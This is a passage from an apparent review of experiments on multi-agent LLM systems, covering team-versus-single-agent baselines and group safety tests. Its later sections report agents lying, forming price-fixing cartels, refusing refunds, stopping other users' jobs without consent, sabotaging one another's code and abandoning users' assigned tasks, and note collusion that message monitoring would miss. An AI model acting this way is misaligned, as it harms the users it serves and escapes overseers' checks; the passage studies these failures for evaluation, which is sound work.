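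### Components that fit each other

All of these experiments assume that moving a component to another system changes only the components around it. That is reasonable for a retriever that returns the same paragraphs whatever model reads them, but doubtful for a model and scaffold that a company has developed together. METR notes that Anthropic and OpenAI optimised their coding tools for their own models. It tested GPT-5 in Codex to make a direct comparison, and acknowledges that GPT-5-Codex, a separate version of the model, might use that scaffold much better. The problem can also arise without any training. Zhang and colleagues mention a scaffold that developers had tuned around one model and that gave a lower score with another.

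Suppose two companies each train a model in their own scaffold, and an experimenter tries all four pairings:

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 70% |

Both models average 65%, and so do both scaffolds. Someone who looked only at average effects would conclude that neither choice matters, although the right pairing adds 10 points. A full factorial experiment reveals this interaction, but not how good model A would have been if its developer had trained it in scaffold B from the start. Finding that out would require training each model in each scaffold, which takes four training runs instead of two. Outsiders cannot do that with a company's model, so they can only compare the finished packages.

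Components that adapt during use cause a similar difficulty. Suppose the company replaces the research assistant's drafting model after six months of use. The memory is full of notes that the old model wrote for itself, and the planner may have learned to phrase its steps to suit that model. This mismatch lowers the new model's score in the first week. By the third month, the memory and the planner may have adjusted, and the score could be higher. An experiment that starts every run from a clean state measures neither score, though the first matters to a company that wants to know whether an upgrade will disrupt its service, and the second to a company choosing a model for the next two years.

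## Experiments that compare one agent with many

A developer can also change the number of agents and keep the rest of the system fixed, but the effect is hard to isolate because a team usually uses more computation than one agent. Five agents that discuss a question for three rounds call the model 15 times, while one agent might call it once. If the five score higher, the reason could be the discussion or the 14 extra calls.

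*ST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, compares GPT-5 answering in one turn with ten automatically designed teams. GPT-5 scores 11 out of 100. Nine of the teams beat it, and the best scores 32. But the teams lead largely because they produce usable numbers for more of the questions. When they do, the strongest teams meet about the same share of the targets as GPT-5 alone. A single agent that could retry after a failed output might have closed much of the gap.

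### What a matched baseline holds equal

A matched baseline has the same budget as the team. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six ways to measure that budget: tokens spent on reasoning, total tokens, money, time, the number of separate attempts, and calls to outside tools or checkers. Testers can rarely match all six. For example, a team that works in parallel usually finishes sooner than one agent that writes the same number of tokens. Testers should therefore decide which quantities to match before they see any results.

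The team and the baseline of separate, non-communicating attempts don't need exactly equal budgets. If the baseline uses no more resources than the team and scores at least as well, coordination has brought no gain over the best uncoordinated use of the team's budget. If the team scores higher, testers can credit coordination only if the baseline used at least as many resources. The result is inconclusive if the team scores higher with more resources or lower with fewer.

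In a study of debate by Choi and colleagues, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, single answers were right 67.0% of the time, averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Five agents that debated reached 71.5%, but a majority vote on their initial answers, before any debate, reached 74.7%. The later rounds therefore made the result worse, and the full debate must also take more computation, because the vote uses only the first round of the same runs.

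Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine published studies in this way. A team of agents beat a single pass in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it no longer led when the baseline was repeated sampling. Most of those 53 original leads were small enough to be due to chance. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion does not describe the literature as a whole.

Giving the baseline one attempt per model call is still not enough, because agents in a debate also read each other's messages. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and read only the previous round's messages, the debate costs as many tokens as

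KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. For five agents and three rounds, this is 15 + 40r. If answers make up a quarter of the tokens, the fair comparison is with 25 attempts. In an experiment with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, a debate of this size cost about as much as 22 attempts. It scored 56.7% on a set of exam questions, while a vote over 16 attempts scored 58.1% with fewer tokens. The uncertainty in the comparison leaves room for an advantage of up to 3.5 points for debate, but not for a large one.

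A simpler method is to give every system the same limit. In *MAC-Bench* (2026), each task has a limit of 5, 10 or 15 million tokens across all model calls, for both single agents and teams. This is easy to enforce, but one system may stop long before the limit while another uses all of it, so testers still need to report how many tokens each one used.

### Separate attempts and communicating teams

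*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compares two measures. *Best@k* is the best result from *k* agents that work separately, and *Team@k* is the result from *k* agents that communicate while they work. If every agent has the same model and allowance, a difference between the two comes from communication and its consequences.

Testers can calculate best@k from a pool of single runs. If *s* of *n* runs succeed,

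best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* runs drawn from the pool all failed. In one computer game from the study, 6 of 64 single runs succeeded, or 9.4%. Best@3 is therefore 1 − 30,856/41,664, or 25.9%. Teams of three won the same game in 90% of their trials.

Best@k is a reasonable baseline when someone can tell which attempt succeeded, as in a game or a program with reliable tests. Otherwise, a majority vote is more realistic, and best@k may be too high a bar for the team.

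### Six team designs under one protocol

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, built BenchAgent, a test environment in which six published team designs and a single agent use the same model (GPT-4.1), tools and scoring. They tested each system three times on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and tool use. The last column gives each system's token use relative to the single agent's.

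| System | Accuracy | Difference from single agent | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | – | 1.00 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | +3.1 | 1.27 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | −1.7 | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | −2.0 | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | −7.3 | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | −8.1 | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | −8.8 | 0.49 |

Only EvoAgent, which generates its team with an evolutionary algorithm, beat the single agent, and it did so in all three runs. But it used 27% more tokens, so its lead does not show that coordination helped. About two thirds of its extra correct answers came from BBH, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Without BBH, its lead falls from 3.1 points to 1.2.

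The losses also need careful interpretation. ChatEval and LLM-Debate lost despite using more tokens than the single agent, which is good evidence that these designs used their tokens poorly. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used only a third to a half of the single agent's tokens, so they might have lost because they did less work. All systems had the same step limits, but these did not equalize token use.

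The averages conceal large differences between tasks. ChatEval gained 22 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, but on 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition it answered correctly in only 4 of 90 attempts, against 44 for the single agent. Fu and colleagues rebuilt the published designs to fit their environment, so the results apply to these versions and may understate the originals' performance. Most questions were short, which gave a team little work to divide.

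In a separate test, they ran each system once on GAIA, the set of assistant tasks that Starace used. The single agent solved 37.6% of the 165 tasks, and Jarvis, the best of the six teams, solved 46.7%. A workflow that Anthropic's Claude Code put together at run time, which also ran on GPT-4.1, solved 66.7%. Of the 26 hardest tasks, the workflow solved 18 and the single agent solved 5.

In this last comparison, the scaffold changed along with the number of agents. Claude Code created agents as it ran, but it also used its own software for running them, its own execution limits and a different way of batching the tasks. Fu and colleagues did not test Claude Code with a single agent. Its workflow recorded about 53,000 tokens per task, compared with 460,000 for the single agent, which suggests that it did not do better by using more tokens, though its traces show only part of what it did. The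 result shows that a much better system was possible with GPT-4.1, but not whether that system needed more than one agent.

### Teams that build web applications

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI, used newer models and larger tasks. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications from written specifications, work that divides naturally into parts such as a database and an interface. Each model worked both alone and as the leader of a team, at two levels of reasoning effort. The leader could run up to five subagents at once and was told to divide the work, delegate each part, and then combine and check the results. Other agents then clicked through the finished applications, and the score was the share of tests that passed.

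| | Score, alone → team | Cost per application | Median time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium effort | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum effort | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 |
| Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 |

Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only the first difference in score, 7.3 points, is statistically significant (p = 0.005), even after correcting for four comparisons. The other results do not rule out a benefit from teams. For Opus at maximum effort, the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +8.3 points, which includes a gain as large as Sol's.

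Each of the eight setups ran once. With 50 applications, the intervals reflect some of the variation between runs, but a temporary fault affecting one whole setup could look like a difference between one agent and a team.

Nobody matched the budgets, but Sol's results at two effort levels allow a rough comparison at equal cost. Its team cost $3.07 at medium effort and scored 84.9%. Linear interpolation between the single agent's results at $1.22 and $4.82 gives about 83.5% at that cost, or about 85% using the logarithm of cost. A single agent might therefore have roughly matched the team's one clear gain for the same money, if an intermediate effort level had been available and the score had risen smoothly. The team was faster, finishing in 12 minutes, while the single agent at maximum effort needed 38. The other model, Opus, working alone at medium effort, scored slightly higher than Sol's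 maximum-effort team at less than half the cost.

Most of the extra cost comes from rereading, because each subagent resends its whole context, including the specification and its work so far, every time it calls the model. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for Opus alone.

The two leaders also organised their teams differently. Sol divided the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus usually began by writing a shared contract for how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves. This helps explain why Sol's teams saved time and Opus's did not. It also means the experiment compared different kinds of team, even though Vals AI gave both models the same instructions.

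### Agents that share discoveries

Park and colleagues found much larger gains with teams in which every agent got the whole task and none had a special role. The agents shared a folder with a log of findings, failures and scores. Each had to claim a different approach at the start and was supposed to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules, the goal and the controls, and each game has six to ten levels. Park and colleagues used 25 games and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model that usually fails them. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily, which would leave no room for a team to do better than a single agent.

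| Agents | Games solved by a team | Best of the same number working separately | Separate agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

A team was therefore as effective as at least four times as many separate agents, and the multiple rose from 4.3 for three agents to 6.6 for five. These multiples are imprecise because they depend on only a few wins. All the five-agent teams' wins came in four of the 25 games. The published rates imply that single agents won one game 6 times in 64 runs, two games once each, and the other 22 never. One win in 64 runs gives a best@33 of 33/64, or 52%, for that game. If the one winning run in either of those two games had failed, matching the team of five would have taken all 64 agents instead of 33.

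The evidence that communication helped is stronger than the evidence for any particular multiple. In the game LP85, single agents failed in all 64 trials, while teams of five won 13 of 20. The average team of five communicating agents also got further than five separate agents in 18 of the 25 games, and less far in the other 7.

Every agent had the same allowance of game actions, but the teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents. The extra tokens do not explain the result, because separate agents would have needed 3.8 to 4.9 times the team's tokens to solve as many games. Park and colleagues also gave a single agent five times the usual allowance of actions in two games. In one of them, LP85, no more than 10% of these runs got past any level, while the team won 65% of the time. In the other, the team won 15% of the time and five separate agents about 8%,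 while the single agent with the larger allowance never won. Communication had already helped in both games, so this test gives little evidence about the rest.

A simple model shows why sharing discoveries could help with a task that nobody can divide. Suppose a task needs two breakthroughs. Agent A would take 1 hour to find the first and 9 to find the second, while agent B would take 8 and 2. Working separately, both need 10 hours. If they share what they find, A provides the first breakthrough after 1 hour and B the second 2 hours later, so they finish in 3. In general, if X_ij is the time that agent *i* needs for stage *j* of *m* stages,

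separate time = minᵢ (X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im)

team time = minᵢ X_i1 + minᵢ X_i2 + … + minᵢ X_im

The team's time can never be longer in this model, because a different agent can be the fastest at each stage. But the model assumes that the agents recognise a breakthrough at once and can pass it on without using any time or resources. It also assumes that they keep searching in different ways afterwards, because if all five follow the same idea, they search no faster than one.

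The traces from another task, packing irregular shapes into a small rectangle, contain such a sequence. One agent suggested placing each piece where it touched the most occupied cells, but its program was slow. A second agent implemented the idea from the message alone and made the search fast enough to use. A third extended it to count contact with the walls of the rectangle too. This run scored 0.945, above the previous record of 0.894. It was the best of 20 runs by teams of three, while the best of 60 single-agent runs scored 0.883. Both sets of runs had the same total agent-hours, but comparing only the best runs is weak evidence of how a typical team performs.

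Communication did not help when agents had too little budget. When five agents had to share one agent's allowance of actions, none got past the first level of LP85, and a single agent with the whole allowance did better. Across the ARC-AGI-3 games, agents working separately also did better than communicating agents until each had written about 400,000 tokens. Agents have to put effort into coordinating before they make the discoveries that justify it.

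A team of two agents also did no better than two separate agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the official check runs only after the agents have finished. One agent solved 52.5% of the tasks, a team of two solved 60.7%, and at least one of two separate agents succeeded on 62.4%. Park and colleagues attribute this to weak feedback, since agents that cannot tell whether a partial solution is an improvement have nothing reliable to share. That is plausible, but the difference of 1.7 points could be due to chance. The comparison also favoured the separate agents, because they succeeded if either of their two results passed the official check, while the team had to submit a single result.

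### Whether the task divides

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, looked for a rule to predict when a team will help. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that work separately until a final step joins their outputs, agents that debate, agents under an orchestrator, and a mixture of the last two. They tested 260 configurations across nine models and six benchmarks. They matched the total number of reasoning rounds, so each agent in a team had fewer rounds than an agent working alone.

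| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. The 81% gain is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the 70% loss is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%.

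The traces suggest a reason for the two extremes. In a financial analysis, one agent can study regulation and news, another can read company filings, and a third can examine the effects on operations, while an orchestrator combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, an agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the object, and each step depends on the one before. Teams still assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though a single agent did both in almost no time.

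Such messages use up a limited token budget. Kim and colleagues report about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every kind of system. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average, which leaves about 670 tokens per turn, while the mixed team took 44.3 turns, which leaves about 110 tokens per turn. On a task where every turn requires careful reasoning, this difference could explain much of the loss.

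This explanation of the results came after the fact. Kim and colleagues calculated a complexity score for each benchmark, based partly on how much its steps depend on one another, but financial analysis scored 0.41 and Minecraft 0.42. The score could not have predicted that teams would nearly double performance on financial analysis and halve it on Minecraft. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* summarizes the results by saying that teams can gain greatly on parallel work and lose on sequential work. The two benchmarks added after the first version of the study, software repairs and command-line tasks, fit that summary less clearly than the original four, and neither produced another large gain.

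Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict scores from properties of the model, the task and the team. It suggests that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In the two added benchmarks, the results matched this rule in 15 of 16 cases. But each case had only 20 tasks, and chance would produce part of the pattern, because a single agent that scores well by luck can pass the 45% mark and also make the team look worse by comparison. When Kim and colleagues accounted for their 260 results coming from only six benchmarks, the term for this effect was no longer statistically significant. The term that stayed significant shows only that systems score higher on tasks where single agents score higher.

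The full model has 20 parameters and explains 37% of the variation in held-out results. A version that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The full model picked the best of the five designs in 87% of held-out configurations, which would be useful for a new language model on a familiar benchmark. Predictions for a new kind of task are much less reliable.

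### Where the experiments agree and conflict

Teams of agents can help in two ways, which need different kinds of task. The agents can divide a task into parts, as in the financial analyses and perhaps Sol's web applications. Or they can all attempt the whole task and copy each other's progress, as in ARC-AGI-3. Most of BenchAgent's questions offer little opportunity for either, so it is not surprising that five of its six designs fell behind.

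Agents can copy progress only if they recognise it. The games reported when an agent had completed a level, and the packing task gave every program a score. In a debate about an exam question, agents have only one another's opinions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested how much the content of the agents' messages helps by giving each of five agents part of the evidence for a four-option question. The debates reached the right answer 18.2% of the time. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the messages with ones from unrelated questions, accuracy was 24.8%, about what guessing would give. One agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%. The experiment shows that a team can fail to use the information it needs even when its members hold all of it between them. It does not show that debate is generally harmful, because the agents ran on a small model and the version with irrelevant messages used more tokens.

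The link between a model's strength and its gain from a team is less simple. Sol gained from a team at medium effort, when it had the most room to improve, which fits the idea that teams help where single agents struggle. But in Fu and colleagues' GAIA tests with the weaker model Qwen3-32B, the single agent solved only 31% of tasks and all six teams did worse. With GPT-4.1, three of the six teams beat the single agent. A model may need to be good enough to use what other agents tell it but still have room to improve. This is a guess, because the GAIA figures come from single runs.

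Differences in budget may explain why teams did far better than single agents in ARC-AGI-3 but far worse in Minecraft, even though both tasks have stages that build on one another. The five-agent teams in ARC-AGI-3 wrote about 24 million tokens, thousands of times as many as Kim and colleagues report per trial, although the two studies may not count tokens in quite the same way. Park and colleagues' own teams failed when they had to share one agent's allowance. But the Minecraft teams also divided the task instead of attempting it in parallel, and the models were different, so budget may not be the main cause. An experiment could test this by giving every member of a Minecraft team its own copy of the task and a full budget.

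Other differences have no good explanation yet. In both ChatEval and LLM-Debate, agents respond to each other's answers, but on IFEval one system gained 22 points and the other lost 10. It is also unclear whether Opus's teams were slow and expensive because of the model itself or how it organised them. Vals AI could test this by making Opus follow Sol's plan of parallel work, and Sol follow Opus's plan of a shared contract and successive waves.

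## Experiments on behaviour that arises between agents

The number of tasks solved measures only part of what changes when agents work together. A group may do things that none of its members does alone, and testing each agent separately will miss them. Some of these behaviours are useful. For example, teams of five won at a computer game that single agents lost 64 times out of 64. Others are harmful, and components that each pass a safety test alone may be unsafe together.

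*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the harms according to the agents' goals. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and *conflict* is the same failure among agents with different goals. *Collusion* is cooperation among agents that should compete, as when sellers agree on prices. Hammond and colleagues complained that developers tested AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact.

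Eighteen months later, in August 2026, little had changed. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson writes that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. Anderson names two exceptions among the tests in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. The card for Claude Opus 5 includes some basic tests of group abilities, and other cards use Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. Such tests are useful because they can reveal harmful behaviour, as the Arena did when Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and refuse refunds after Anthropic introduced training to make it resist hostile agents. Anthropic blamed this training and some business training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out for Opus 4.8.

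### A group search for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on groups of Claude agents. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They had identical instructions and a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings before a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21.

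Coordination explains much less of this difference than the totals suggest. The group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million. Since the group found flaws at a roughly constant rate, it would have found about 64 with 6.5 million tokens. The group could also search anywhere, while Anthropic limited the independent agents to the core directories, and roughly half of the group's flaws were outside those directories. In the core directories alone, the group would have found about 32 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, compared with the independent agents' 21. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that basis. This comparison is still rough, because the group used some of its tokens to search elsewhere. A cleaner test would give independent agents the whole code and 27 million tokens.

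Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. A tester who wants to know how many flaws the model could find in total would therefore need to run both methods. The agents in the group chose where to look, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Running only the independent agents would have given a large underestimate, whether because they did not coordinate, because their search was restricted or because they had a smaller budget.

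### Safe agents in unsafe teams

Researchers can test whether a team of agents is less safe than its members by giving the same task and the same model to a single agent and to a team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on twelve tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics. Ten of the tasks involved writing consulting proposals for situations based on cases that US federal agencies brought against companies. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics.

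The single agents scored 2.92 points higher than the teams on a seven-point ethics scale. They refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but they still scored 2.27 points higher when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Refusing had little effect inside a team because the other agents stopped emailing the agent that refused and continued without it.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one of their tasks, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program can do both, because treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that meets the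 95% target, costs at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents have to choose a compromise.

With Mythos Preview, programs written by a team of one manager and eight programmers caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's safety from the model's behaviour alone, or even from the same team's behaviour on a different task.

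The traces suggest that no agent in the sepsis teams took responsibility for the whole program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice the missed patients and try to fix the problem. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours in a regression, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. This is good evidence for their explanation but not proof, because another difference between teams and single agents could cause both the missing tests and the missed patients. The same behaviours explained the gap less well in the news task.

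Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file.

### When each user has their own agent

The agents in those teams all worked for the same client. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, each agent serves a different user, and the users share something scarce. In the study's four environments, researchers' agents run jobs on a shared computing budget, programmers' agents share the machines that check code before a release, patients' agents seek urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip. In each environment, the study compares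 a coordinator (one agent that serves all the users) with a team in which each user has an agent and the agents can message one another.

| Environment | What the score measures | Opus 5, coordinator → team | Sonnet 5, coordinator → team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% → 30% | 32% → 12% |
| Code release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% → 81% | 93% → 78% |
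| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% → 71% | 74% → 65% |

In the fourth environment, one user makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams did.

The reasons differed between environments. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, or from 2.6 active agents per team to 1.6. The larger teams also had different jobs to run, so size may not be the only cause. In the code release, the order in which teams merged changes matched the changes' importance for only 19% to 49% of pairs, compared with at least 97% for the coordinator.

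Scattered information was the biggest problem for some models at the clinic. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, the team of GPT-5.6-sol agents was 4 points behind its coordinator. When the facts arrived over several calls, sometimes from relatives, it was 36 points behind. But more communication did not always help. Opus 5 teams did better when the agents could not message each other (81.0% against 69.5%), perhaps because they could still leave notes in the patients' records.

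The personal assistants often placed an order before reading their messages. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of cases, but it had the request in its context in only 47% to 67%. Part of this gap therefore comes from the scaffold, which allowed an agent to place an order before reading its messages.

A group score can also hide bad behaviour. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a developer who optimised only the group score might encourage it.

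### Fixes, and the cost of the benchmark

Paliskara and colleagues found a fix for each environment, but none that worked in all of them. In the computing-budget environment, they added a team lead with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. In the code release, telling the agents the order of importance and having the lead drop the least important change raised both models to 97%.

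Clinic teams reached 95% with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5 after they were given three more instructions: to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on facts that come through another caller, and to finish the booking before ending the call. These scores are higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator ran without the new instructions, which might have helped it too.

For the personal assistants, when failed runs were repeated with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs and 62% of the Sonnet 5 runs succeeded. When they were repeated without the software, 46% and 30% succeeded, so the software accounts for a gain of about 30 points. Without that control, its effect would have looked about twice as large.

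All these fixes require someone with authority over the whole group, or at least over the platform. The coordinator has a similar advantage because it sees every user's request in one context. Users from competing companies might not agree to share their requests with one agent, so this design won't always be available. The coordinator is better used as a baseline for measuring how much is lost when separate agents handle the requests.

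The three environments other than the code release make up a benchmark called MAMUBench. It has 74 scenarios, and running each once with a team of communicating Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. Twenty runs per scenario, the study's default, would take about 68 billion. Running the benchmark once with every type of team and the coordinator takes 5.4 billion tokens, and 370 hours if the runs are done one after another. Few outside groups can afford enough repeats to detect small differences between systems.

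### Six ways for a group to fail

A group-level safety test should cover more than the failures a particular team happened to show. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes six failure modes that can arise even when one organisation controls every agent. Some have much more experimental support than others.

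A *cascading reliability failure* starts with one agent's mistake, which other agents accept and build on. In the report's example, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and other agents buy materials, reorganise a factory and book trucks for the larger number. Reid and colleagues suggest planting such an error in a simulation and measuring the damage.

Anthropic tested one link in such a chain. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted true reports. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. The agent had no other agents to pass its errors on to, so the experiment does not show how far a false report would spread.

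*Communication failures* include messages that are ambiguous, go unread or never get sent. A tester can find unread messages, like those in the group orders, by checking whether each message entered the recipient's context in time. It is harder to detect when an agent does not share information, but a tester can create conditions in which this can happen. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of runs, and groups of other models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

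The low scores could also come from *conformity bias*, the tendency of agents to reinforce one another's errors. An agent may never mention its decisive fact, or it may mention the fact and then give way to the majority. The final vote looks the same in both cases, so testers need the traces to tell them apart. They could also make every agent state its private facts before the discussion starts.

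Making agents more sceptical would help against a lying scout, but it would also make them less likely to believe the one colleague who has the decisive fact. A safety suite should include both tests, so that evaluators can notice when a system improves on one by getting worse on the other.

Agents that share a model can also make the same mistake without influencing one another. Reid and colleagues call this *monoculture collapse*. Shared causes of failure also make redundant checkers less useful. In one Anthropic run, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their separate copies of a project the same name. That was harmless, but similar behaviour can overload a shared resource. When agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. To tell monoculture from conformity,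 testers can run the agents without communication. If they still make the same choice, the cause is something they have in common. Anthropic used only Claude models, so its results do not show how much a mixture of models would help.

*Deficient theory of mind* is a failure to consider what other agents know, want and are likely to do. Anthropic's shared software project gives indirect evidence of it. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. The 80-agent Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 groups proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Groups based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes. All the games were bad, whether the agents organised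 themselves, had fixed roles or took orders from a chief executive.

Judged only by the share of merged changes, Mythos Preview would seem to coordinate well, when its agents had mostly avoided the need to coordinate. Changes could also conflict for reasons other than the agents' poor understanding of each other. Reid and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which each agent predicts what the others will do next and the tester compares the predictions with what happens. Neither Anthropic nor Paliskara and colleagues ran such a test.

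### Conflict and collusion

The last of the six, *mixed motive dynamics*, has the most support. It arises when agents pursue their own objectives and the group does badly as a result, as with the shared computing budget. Anthropic produced a more extreme case, inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and at first none had any information about the others. With every model tested, the agents treated each other's work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it.

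Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model, for four hours each time. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out or never reached a settlement. But some of the Mythos truces came only after one agent had shut the others out and then reversed it. A truce may not be what the users wanted, either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers gave up the task their users had assigned. The agents could have asked a person to decide instead. A score for this test should therefore include the damage done along the way and whether any agent asked a human to decide.

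Agents can also cooperate when they should compete. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product at equal costs and instructed each to maximise its own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

Anthropic counts both cases as collusion, but the evidence for the first is stronger. Sellers with equal costs may also charge equal prices when they compete fiercely, but those prices will be close to cost. To establish collusion without messages, a tester has to show that prices stayed well above that level. Monitoring the agents' messages would not be enough, because agents may collude without sending any.

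Price-fixing between companies falls outside the scope of Reid and colleagues' report, which covers agents under one organisation. The sepsis teams also don't fit well anywhere on the list. Their programmers mostly did what the manager had assigned, and no assignment included the safety of the finished program. A group-level test should therefore include a fault outside every agent's assigned task, and record whether any agent finds it and fixes or reports it.

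### Whether small groups predict large ones

Most of these experiments used between 3 and 80 agents, all controlled by one research team. An open group could have thousands of agents with different owners. A small simulation can show that a failure is possible, but the failure may become more or less common as the group grows.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which random pairs of agents choose between two words and score points if their choices match. Each agent has a record of only its own recent encounters, but the whole population usually settles on one word. Populations above a certain size always settle on the same word, even with some models that show no preference when tested alone. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. With one pair of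 words, GPT-4o populations settled on the favoured word in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and in all runs at the largest, so testing only small groups would have made the bias look mild.

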